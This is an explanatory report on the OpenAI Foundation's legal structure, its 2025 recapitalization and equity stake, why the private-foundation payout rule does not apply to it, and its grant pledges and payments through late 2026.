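# Frontier AI labs' nonprofit foundations and their research grants

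## What is a frontier lab's nonprofit parent?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few of these companies answer to a body without shareholders, which is the lab's nonprofit parent if it is a charity with legal power over the business. The main example is the OpenAI Foundation, legally named OpenAI, Inc. until it was renamed. It owns part of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that makes ChatGPT, and appoints its directors. The foundation also makes grants, and on paper it is one of the richest charities in the world. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

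Other leading labs have different arrangements. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its board, but the trust makes no grants and the company has no grantmaking parent. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary shareholder-owned company.

### Charities, foundations and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit can charge for its work and end a year with a surplus, but it has no owners who could receive that surplus as a dividend. In the United States, charities typically hold a tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers organisations that exist exclusively for charitable, scientific, educational and similar purposes, according to the IRS guide *Exempt organization types*. A charity's main activities must advance its mission, and it may not operate for anyone's private benefit. Lawyers who advise nonprofits were already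 asking whether OpenAI met both conditions when investors valued its business at $157 billion, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*.

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. It can qualify by being a certain kind of institution, such as a church, hospital or school, or by drawing its support from many sources. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* describes a private foundation as typically controlled by a family or a small group and funded by a few large gifts and investment income. The stricter rules the IRS lists for private foundations include a tax on investment income, restrictions on dealings with insiders, a required yearly payout of about 5% of investment assets and limits on how much of a business the foundation may hold.

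A nonprofit called a "foundation" may legally be either a private foundation or a public charity. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains, so the payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it. It looks unusual for a public charity because it received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, a figure reported in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). After it changed its name, some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill disagrees, and her *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* sets out how and why it still qualifies as a public charity. Its status matters because the limits on private foundations' business holdings would be awkward for a charity whose wealth is almost entirely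 one company's stock.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as the shareholders' interests. The form is fairly common; Anthropic and the clothing company Patagonia are both PBCs. The board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report about the good and harm the company does, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Becoming a PBC therefore does not by itself make a company put its mission first. If anything makes OpenAI do so, it is the nonprofit above the company.

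A nonprofit can be a company's parent because control of a business can be separated from ownership. Ordinary shares carry a claim on profits and usually some votes. But a company can also issue a special class of stock whose holder picks the directors, regardless of that holder's share of the profits. In a partnership, the general partner runs the business while the limited partners mostly supply money. OpenAI first used a partnership and later used a special class of stock.

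Charities have controlled companies before. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug maker behind several diabetes and weight-loss medicines and uses income from its stake to fund research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes this arrangement as more common in Europe. In California in the 1990s, nonprofit health insurers could become for-profit companies only after permanently setting aside their charitable assets. The grantmakers that came out of those deals, including the California Endowment, had boards separate from the companies that had produced the money, and they give grants without controlling a business.

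### From laboratory to capped profit

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated aim was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI 2015). In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it told the IRS that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or play a role in developing commercial products. The research goals it listed included a robot that could do housework and an agent that could solve many different games. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash over the life of the project, along with computing credits and discounts.

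By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that they would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors would not give that much, and investors would want a return. So OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with the nonprofit as general partner and investors and employees as limited partners. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

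Each investor negotiated a cap on returns, set as a multiple of the money invested, and any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In the first round, the multiple was 100. In the example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after the stake had generated $1 billion. If the stake generated $3 billion in total, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

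OpenAI presented this as a way to ensure that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. The nonprofit would get almost everything in the extreme outcomes OpenAI said it expected if it succeeded, but little or nothing in any outcome short of enormous success. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps in later rounds, but according to 2023 press reports collected in the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post was written.

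Meanwhile, the nonprofit shrank because most of its staff had moved to the partnership. WTOP News found in its tax filings that its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. It kept control of the partnership, along with some fellowships and policy work. The OpenAI Foundation, the legal parent of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, reported gross receipts of $691,271 on its 2024 tax return.

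In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power over the company to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He soon returned to the job, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of the board, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) recounts.

### The plan to separate, and the reversal

By then, investors had become much more important to OpenAI than donors had ever been. Microsoft's investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. Late that year, other investors joined a $6.6 billion round on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company without profit caps, according to Mint.

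In December 2024 OpenAI's board published a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and it would hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The two main reasons OpenAI gave were that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity, and that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do anything beyond controlling the for-profit. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up that control and become rather like the Californian health foundations, which are wealthy but no longer run the businesses they came from.

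Labour groups, civil-rights groups, charities and other foundations opposed the conversion, and more than 60 of them joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, mattered more because state attorneys general supervise charities. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course. Altman told employees in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would stay in control, and he credited the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Fortune (2025) reported the decision as the end of a months-long attempt to convert.

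The reversal applied only to control. The company would still become a PBC and remove its profit cap. Altman argued that a cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense with many strong competitors.

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets and would not oppose the deal in court. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives."

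Whether the nonprofit gained or lost by the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. In a simplified model, the investors' and employees' caps total C and the business eventually returns V. Under the old promise, the nonprofit would receive nothing until V passed C, then V − C. With ordinary stock, it receives a fixed share of V from the first dollar, 26% on the figures at closing. The two are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. The stock is worth more below that point, while the old promise would have been worth far more well above it. If V were ten times C, for example, the nonprofit would receive 9C under the old promise but 2.6C with the stock. This model leaves out timing, later share issues and a warrant that would narrow the gap by giving the foundation extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

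Critics looked mostly at the extreme cases. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a sale at fair value would have left the nonprofit with over half of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and AI-policy advocates who had campaigned over the restructuring, calls the deal a major loss for the public but grants that the stock lets the nonprofit start spending sooner. That advantage is real, because a charity cannot make grants from profits above a cap that nobody has yet reached.

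### Who owns and who appoints

In a diagram of the resulting structure, the foundation is at the top, with nothing above it because a nonprofit has no owners. The company is below the foundation, and the investors are beside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the investors at closing were Microsoft, with roughly 27% of the shares, and a group of current and former employees and other investors, with 47%.

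The investors and the foundation all own the same kind of ordinary stock in the company. Only the foundation also holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Class N stock also lets it remove directors, though others can remove them too. Microsoft therefore appoints none of the directors, even though it owned slightly more of the company than the foundation did at closing.

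The company's directors then choose and supervise its management, as in any corporation. Altman is chief executive and also a director of both the company and the foundation, so the layers are less separate than this structure suggests. The foundation's board had 11 members in October 2026, nine of whom were also directors of the company, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026 and who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

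### Governing and giving

The foundation governs the company and gives money away. It governs by choosing the company's directors and by overseeing safety through a committee of its own board. A charity could do either job without the other. Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit did much more governing than giving, at least on paper. Under the December 2024 plan, it would have given money away but no longer governed the company.

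People who discuss the foundation often mean only its grantmaking. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit employed anyone to do AI safety research. He answered that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit was not designed to do research itself, but objects that Taylor's description leaves out the oversight that the attorneys general had made a condition of the deal. One answer under questioning is weak evidence of how a board behaves, but it fits the public record. Grants are much easier to see there than governance, because each grant has a recipient and an amount, while a board that questions a product launch may leave no public trace.

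Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders intended is just as important as whether its wealth is going to charitable ends, which is what people tend to ask about. Grant totals don't measure whether the product serves humanity.

The two jobs can also conflict, because the foundation's money is stock in the company it governs. Directors who hold back a profitable model on safety grounds may be reducing the foundation's future grants. Taylor presents the foundation's stake as a strength, because the foundation has more to give when the company does better.

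## Where does the foundation's money come from, and how fast must it spend?

Almost all of the foundation's wealth is stock in the company it controls, and US law sets no minimum that it must spend each year. In the October 2025 recapitalization it received 26% of the company's ordinary equity, which Taylor valued at about $130 billion, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The foundation also received a warrant, a conditional right to more shares. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the condition is that the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI called the extra shares "significant additional equity" but did not disclose the number.

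### The 2025 balance sheet

The New York Times obtained the foundation's tax filing for 2025 and first reported on it on 1 December 2026. The foundation started the year with about $14 million. It ended the year with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to the Times report as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total of about $167 billion puts it ahead of Harvard University, the Kaiser Permanente hospitals and the country's two biggest private foundations, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation. If the foundation still held 26% of OpenAI in December 2025, the equity figure implies that the company was worth about $539 billion, a little more than in October.

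The rights are very probably the warrant. Taylor's announcement mentioned only the equity and additional ownership at a valuation milestone, and the Times noted that the 26% does not include the rights. 金融界's Chinese account of the filing, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), calls them warrants.

If so, the filing lets us estimate the warrant's minimum size. A conditional right to a share can't be worth more today than the share itself, because the holder may never get the share. A warrant worth $26.8 billion must therefore cover shares worth at least $26.8 billion at the year-end price, or about 5% of the company. It presumably covers more, since a tenfold rise is far from certain. If the company issued no other shares, a warrant for exactly 5% would raise the foundation's stake from 26% to just under 30%.

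The company's value has risen since then. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* gives a later figure for the foundation's equity in its title, and Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A full 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI used in August. The $200 billion figure suggests that new share issues had already cut the stake to 23% or 24%, though it is too round to be sure.

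### Turning shares into grants

A foundation that owns a profitable company can live on dividends, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does. The OpenAI Foundation probably can't do this for some years. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, reports that the company is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. So the foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or get cash from somewhere else.

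While the company is unlisted, the foundation could sell shares privately to an investor or take part in a tender offer, in which a buyer offers existing holders a set price for their shares. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* describes one from August 2026, in which OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. Early investors can often sell in such offers too, so the foundation might be able to join a future one. But even if the foundation had been the only seller in August, it would have raised only about 5% of the value of its year-end equity.

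The foundation could borrow against its shares instead of selling them. It would owe interest, and if the share price fell, the lender could demand more collateral or sell the shares while the price was low.

A public offering would make selling shares much easier. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but has not decided when to go ahead, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Large shareholders usually agree not to sell for the first few months after a listing. After that, US securities rules generally limit a controlling shareholder's unregistered sales in any three months to 1% of the company's shares or an average week's trading, whichever is greater. For a company worth $1 trillion, 1% is $10 billion, so this limit would hardly affect grantmaking on the present scale. The effect on the share price might matter more, because investors could see heavy selling by the company's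 parent as a bad sign.

It is unclear whether the foundation has sold any shares. Slashdot, EconoTimes and 金融界 mention no share sales in their accounts of its filing. But the foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, nearly three times what it had at the start of the year, and 金融界 reports that it paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months before December 2026. The money could have come from a private sale, a loan or a cash gift from the company. The foundation's return for 2026 should show the source, but it may not appear until late 2027.

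The restructuring agreements seem to leave the foundation free to sell its ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain went through the California memorandum point by point, and the first 19 paragraphs contain neither a minimum payout nor a limit on selling those shares. They require the foundation to hold its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. They also require the company to supply the foundation with staff and resources at no cost, which covers some of its running costs without share sales.

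### Why the 5% rule does not apply

The 5% rule applies to private foundations, but the OpenAI Foundation files as a public charity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 includes Schedule A, where a charity justifies that status. The foundation completed the part for organisations that get a substantial share of their support from governments or the general public. A charity automatically qualifies under that part if at least a third of its support over five years comes from public sources.

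From 2020 to 2024 the foundation counted $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in investment income. Its public support was therefore 86.75% ($7.69 million of $8.87 million), far above the threshold. These sums are very small for such an important organisation. Nearly all the gifts arrived in 2020 and 2023, and it received about $9,000 in the other three years combined.

Gifts from a single private donor count as public support only up to 2% of the total, or about $177,000 here. The foundation excluded nothing under this rule, so its $7.69 million must have come either from at least 44 donors or partly from governments and other public charities, whose gifts count in full.

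The recapitalization should not change the result by itself, because the foundation received its stock in exchange for older rights, not as a gift. The formula also excludes gains from selling capital assets, so the foundation can sell billions of dollars of shares without lowering its ratio. Interest and dividends do lower it. If the foundation kept $500 million in the bank at 4%, it would earn $20 million a year, more than twice its total support for all of 2020 to 2024. To keep the ratio above one third, it would need public gifts equal to at least half of its investment income. Otherwise it could try a looser test, which requires only 10% public support but also depends on the charity's circumstances.

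Aprill concludes that the foundation still qualifies as a public charity, but also examines what would happen if it became a private foundation. It would have to spend money to meet the payout rule, and the rule on business holdings could force it to give up control of OpenAI. A private foundation and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, usually measured by the power to vote for directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director through its Class N stock, so selling ordinary shares until it held less than 20% would probably not be enough to comply.

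The foundation's status as a public charity is a poor guide to what it owes the public. A public charity normally has to keep many donors satisfied, but this one no longer depends on gifts.

### What 5% would mean

Five per cent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion a year. The Gates Foundation gave away slightly more in 2025, almost $8.5 billion, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Γουόρεν Μπάφετ* (2026). According to the same article, Warren Buffett is transferring Berkshire Hathaway shares worth $163 billion to four family foundations by the end of 2034. Those are private foundations, so from 2035 they will have to spend at least $8 billion a year between them on grants and running costs.

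In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion over the following year, or 0.6% of its year-end assets. The table compares that sum with a 5% payout and with the $25 billion the foundation has pledged without a time frame. The table assumes that the foundation starts with 26% of the company and raises all the money by selling equity at the year-end value, and that the company issues no new shares.

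| Amount raised | Share of the $167 billion | Share of the $140.2 billion in equity | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.6% | 0.7% | 25.8% |
| $8.35 billion | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.5% |
| $25 billion | 15.0% | 17.8% | 21.4% |

The foundation's equity was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so it could pay for its whole $25 billion commitment by selling about an eighth of that stake. It would still own about a fifth of the company.

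None of these sales would affect the Class N stock, so the foundation would still appoint the directors. But the sales would slightly weaken its protection against other shareholders, who can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If the foundation opposed a removal while holding 26%, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for the removal. After a $25 billion sale, about 85% would be enough.

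The law doesn't require the foundation to spend faster, so the debate is about whether it should do so anyway. Not For Private Gain calls the slow pace surprising because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, money for preparing society should be most useful now.

The foundation has reasons to wait. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and choosing good recipients for billions of dollars takes staff. Buffett's four foundations, which are much older, paid out $2.66 billion in their latest reported year and have until 2035 to reach $8 billion. Waiting has also been profitable so far, since equity that the foundation might have sold at the end of 2025 was worth about 40% more by September.

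Staffing is a better explanation for a slow first year than it would be for a slow third. The investment argument is weaker, especially for work on AI risk. It would justify holding shares for as long as the price keeps rising. It also assumes that a dollar spent after AGI arrives will do as much good as one spent before, which is hard to reconcile with Taylor's own emphasis on having resources "before AGI arrives".

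### What could shrink the stake

OpenAI needs money and will probably issue more shares to raise it. Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that the company is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A sale on those terms would dilute every existing holder by about 1.6%, reducing a 26% stake to 25.6%. If new investors pay a fair price, dilution lowers the foundation's percentage but not the value of its holding, because the company gains cash. Shares issued to employees as pay do not bring in cash in the same way, so their effect on the value of the foundation's holding depends on how much value the employees add.

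A fall in the company's value would do more harm. OpenAI had earlier hoped to raise $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar. EconoTimes reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months before, but CNA reports that the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. The foundation is exposed to these changes because it owns almost nothing besides its stake in OpenAI. If its equity fell to half of the year-end value, the $25 billion commitment would take about 36% of it instead of 18%. The warrant would lose proportionally more, since the company would then have to grow twentyfold to reach the target.

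OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from new shares or from existing holders, who include the foundation. If the company issued new shares, every holder's stake would shrink by the same proportion. The foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%, a loss of about $7 billion at the year-end value. If the foundation supplied all the shares, its stake would fall to 21%, a loss of about $27 billion, which is more than its entire $25 billion commitment.

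Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing in the second case, and OpenAI would have an advantage over competitors whose investors did share the cost. Such a gift would also be hard to reconcile with the foundation's duty to hold its assets for the benefit of Californians. There is no sign that OpenAI intends this, but it could easily rule it out and had not done so as of September 2026.

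### Was the stake a fair exchange?

The foundation gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Not For Private Gain, citing 2023 reporting, says the foundation also had about 2% of the equity. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit a stake of about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations was used. The final 26% was clearly better, but that does not show the price was fair, because the first figure was low.

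In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that becoming a large shareholder would give the nonprofit "expanded resources". It later said that the equity and the warrant together positioned the foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent adviser, and one of the main aims of her review was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. Her decision not to object is some evidence that the terms were fair, because her office had advice that the public lacks. But the announcement doesn't estimate what the nonprofit's old claim was worth, so nobody else can check the result.

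Not For Private Gain argued that a full assessment requires details of the caps and the warrant, which OpenAI had not published. It said the new package was unlikely to match the old rights under the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors.

Based on the 2025 filing, the equity and the rights together came to about 31% of the company's implied value at the end of the year. This is more than the headline 26%, but well below the majority share that Mowshowitz thought a fair sale would have left the foundation.

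How much the old promise would have paid depends on how fast the company grows. According to the 2023 press reports, the caps were to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The warrant's target, a tenfold rise over 15 years, works out to about 17% a year. If the company reached that target just in time, it would have grown more slowly than the caps, and the old promise might have paid little or nothing.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the company's speed of growth. Suppose the company is worth $5 trillion when it reaches the target, and the foundation then owns about 30%, or $1.5 trillion. The foundation would have received more under the old promise only if the caps added up to less than $3.5 trillion by then. If the company took 15 years to get there, the caps would have needed to start below about $230 billion in 2025. If it took five years, they could have started as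 high as $1.4 trillion. This calculation leaves out dilution and treats the company's market value as the total return to be shared. Still, it explains why people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years tend to think the foundation gave up too much, and why the exchange looks much better to people who expect slower growth.

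## How much has been promised, and how much has been paid?

Since mid-2025 the foundation has pledged about $25.5 billion. It has reportedly approved about $1 billion of grants in 2026 and paid several hundred million dollars of that. A pledge is a public statement of intent, while an approval is a decision to give a specific sum to a specific recipient, who is often paid in instalments over several years. News coverage often blurs these stages. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* reports that the foundation "invested" $100 million in a public health initiative, while the American Hospital Association wrote that the coalition running it "will receive" the money.

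### The announced sums

| Date | Sum | Purpose | Latest known stage | Larger pledge it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $50 million | People-First AI Fund, first round | $40.5 million awarded in December 2025 and due for payment that month; $9.5 million awarded in spring 2026 | None |
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Pledge with no deadline | None |
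| 24 March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience, communities | Reportedly approved in full and partly paid | Partly the $25 billion |
| April 2026 | Over $100 million | Alzheimer's research | Approval, with grants being finalised | Both the $25 billion and the $1 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $250 million | Jobs and the economy | Pledge | The $1 billion, at least in part |
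| 13 August 2026 | $100 million | Hepatitis C treatment | Approval | The $1 billion |
| September 2026 | $60 million over three years | Weather forecasts for small farmers | Pledge | The $1 billion, at least in part |
| 15 September 2026 | Over $125 million | Public health data | Approval | Both the $25 billion and the $1 billion |
| 1 October 2026 | $50 million | People-First AI Fund, second round | Approval | The $1 billion |
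| 14 October 2026 | $50 million, jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation | Cities Deliver | Pledge | Probably the $1 billion |

These sums add up to almost $26.8 billion, but that total counts a lot of money twice. Taylor writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the $1 billion includes "early investments" toward the $25 billion. The $25 billion covers only curing diseases and AI resilience, so the Alzheimer's and health-data grants count toward both pledges, while money for jobs and communities counts only toward the $1 billion. The first round of the People-First AI Fund predates both pledges and counts toward neither. Without the double counting, the total is between $25.51 billion and $25.56 billion, depending on how much the foundation is putting into Cities Deliver.

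For most of the smaller sums, the link to the $1 billion has to be inferred from the areas the pledge covers. The OpenAI Foundation states the link outright for the second People-First round. The hepatitis C money could arguably count as spending on curing a disease, but it comes from the AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy programme. In a later recruitment notice, the foundation lists that programme among the areas the $1 billion covers.

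Two of the sums are hard to count toward a one-year pledge. The OpenAI Foundation is spreading the $60 million in *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* over three years, so only about $20 million would fall within the year if the foundation counted money when it was paid and paid the same amount each year. The $250 million for jobs is an "initial" commitment with no end date.

The foundation's share of Cities Deliver is unclear because the two partners announced a joint total of $50 million. The Rockefeller Foundation describes it as a programme for nonprofits and civil society institutions that work with city governments. Grants range from $500,000 to $2 million, so the money would pay for 25 to 100 of them. An equal split would mean $25 million from each partner, but nothing suggests that they agreed to one. Rockefeller also plans follow-on grants to some of its earlier city projects,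 such as a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro, and it is unclear whether these would come out of the $50 million. Applications closed only on 29 November 2026.

### Who is getting the $1 billion?

The sums announced under the $1 billion pledge total about $685 million, or up to $735 million including Cities Deliver. The foundation has identified recipients for at least $250 million of this.

The clearest case is the $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, a collaboration of health organisations, because it has one named recipient and one sum. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president who runs the foundation's work with civil society, writes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that the coalition will use AI to help find patients who have dropped out of care, starting with hepatitis C in four states. Another $50 million is for the 163 nonprofits in the second People-First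 round.

The remaining $100 million is for Alzheimer's research at six institutions. In *AI for Alzheimer’s*, Trefethen names the Arc Institute, the Institute for Protein Design, Mass General Brigham, EvE Bio and the University of California, San Francisco as collaborators. He also quotes a Harvard researcher, so Harvard may be the sixth. He doesn't give an amount for each institution, and the foundation was still finalising the grants when the post was published.

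Some of the health-data money also has known recipients. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe three projects as examples of what the $125 million supports, including one at the University of North Carolina, but don't give the amount for each. Siddarth and Zaremba named no grantees when they announced the $250 million for jobs in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. They said the money would also pay for "direct work" by the foundation, so some of it may never become grants.

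A named recipient may not be the organisation that spends the money. The Common Health Coalition will pass its initial funds on to local partnerships and nonprofits, according to Fierce Healthcare, so the foundation could truthfully report the $100 million as paid before any of it reached a clinic.

### The spending record

The nonprofit's expenses were $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019. Most of the 2018 money paid for its own research laboratory, so these figures are a poor baseline for its giving. Grantable, a database of charities' tax filings, lists total expenses of $1.3 million in 2022, $2.9 million in 2023 and $7.8 million in 2024.

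The OpenAI Foundation made 22 grants in 2024, worth $7.6 million in total, which accounted for almost all of its spending that year. It reported having one employee on its tax return. According to Observer, the grants included $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

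The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to EconoTimes's report on its tax filing. Nearly all of this, $40.5 million, was the first wave of the People-First AI Fund. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), published when the wave was announced, called it OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment so far. The foundation planned to distribute the money by the end of the year, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Foundation Launches Fund To Support Nonprofits Advancing AI*.

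The figure for 2026 is less certain. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that over the previous eight months the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives the same numbers but attributes them to the tax filing, which can't be right because the filing covers 2025. The numbers more likely came from the foundation itself, through a New York Times story on the filing that both reports follow, so the two reports should count as one source.

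Still, the claim is plausible. Eight months before December is early April, when the foundation was finalising its first Alzheimer's grants, and by late summer it described itself in a recruitment notice as "well on our way" to the $1 billion.

The announced sums don't reach $1 billion, though. The table is missing about $265 million of approvals if the whole $250 million for jobs and all of Cities Deliver count as approved, and about $565 million if neither does. Grants for AI resilience, which the table doesn't list separately, could account for much of the gap, as could a voice technology programme that the foundation announced in the second half of September.

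The foundation kept its March promise about four months early if "invest" meant approving grants. If it meant paying them, the foundation has until 24 March 2027 to pay out several hundred million dollars more. A gap between approval and payment is normal for research grants, because funders often hold back later instalments until they have seen some progress.

Outsiders will be able to check much of this when the foundation files its return for 2026, because charities must list each US organisation that received more than $5,000 from them that year.

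### The People-First AI Fund

The fund came out of the 2025 fight over OpenAI's restructuring, when OpenAI convened a temporary commission to give it non-binding advice on its philanthropy. Its members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. According to WTOP News, the commission recommended that OpenAI greatly increase the nonprofit's resources and consult communities extensively about how AI was affecting them. Taylor credits the commission with recommending the fund.

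OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025 and took applications until 8 October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied. On 3 December the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them, or about 7%, averaging $195,000 each. The grantees' work included technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

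These grants were unrestricted, so a grantee could spend the money on any part of its charitable work. One grantee, Merrick Community Services in St. Paul, Minnesota, runs food shelves. Its development director said in MPR News' *Twin Cities nonprofits land funding from OpenAI’s new philanthropic arm* (2025) that the organisation hoped to save staff time on data entry and funder reports.

The foundation's board chose the recipients of the other $9.5 million itself. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* names six: five health organisations and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. The average grant was about $1.6 million, roughly eight times the average in the open call. One recipient, Dollar For, helps patients apply for hospital financial assistance and wants to use AI to eliminate $1 billion of medical debt. Another, Every Cure, uses AI to look for new uses for approved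 drugs.

For the second round, the foundation took applications from 15 June to 15 July 2026 and chose 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The average grant rose to about $307,000. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes three priorities: community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. The grantees include JustFix, which is exploring AI tools to help New York tenants facing eviction, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which wants to make its concert archive searchable.

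This round also opened the fund to some community foundations and regranting organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities*. One grantee, the American Journalism Project, invests in a network of nonprofit newsrooms, so its grant can reach newsrooms that did not apply themselves.

The foundation calls the fund "product-agnostic" because grantees may use any company's AI tools or none. That freedom and the lack of restrictions make the fund a poor way to sell ChatGPT, at least directly. But its two rounds total only $100 million, or 0.4% of the $25 billion pledge.

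### Is the foundation giving too slowly?

The main complaint about pace is based on Altman's forecast that OpenAI will have AGI internally by the end of 2026. By then, the foundation will probably have paid out less than 4% of the $25 billion it pledged, even if every dollar it has paid so far counts towards that pledge. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to pay, and longer in practice because grants for jobs and communities don't count towards it.

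Siddarth and Zaremba, who both work at the foundation, also warn that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to", but in the same post they promised the first initiatives on jobs only for later that year. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme.

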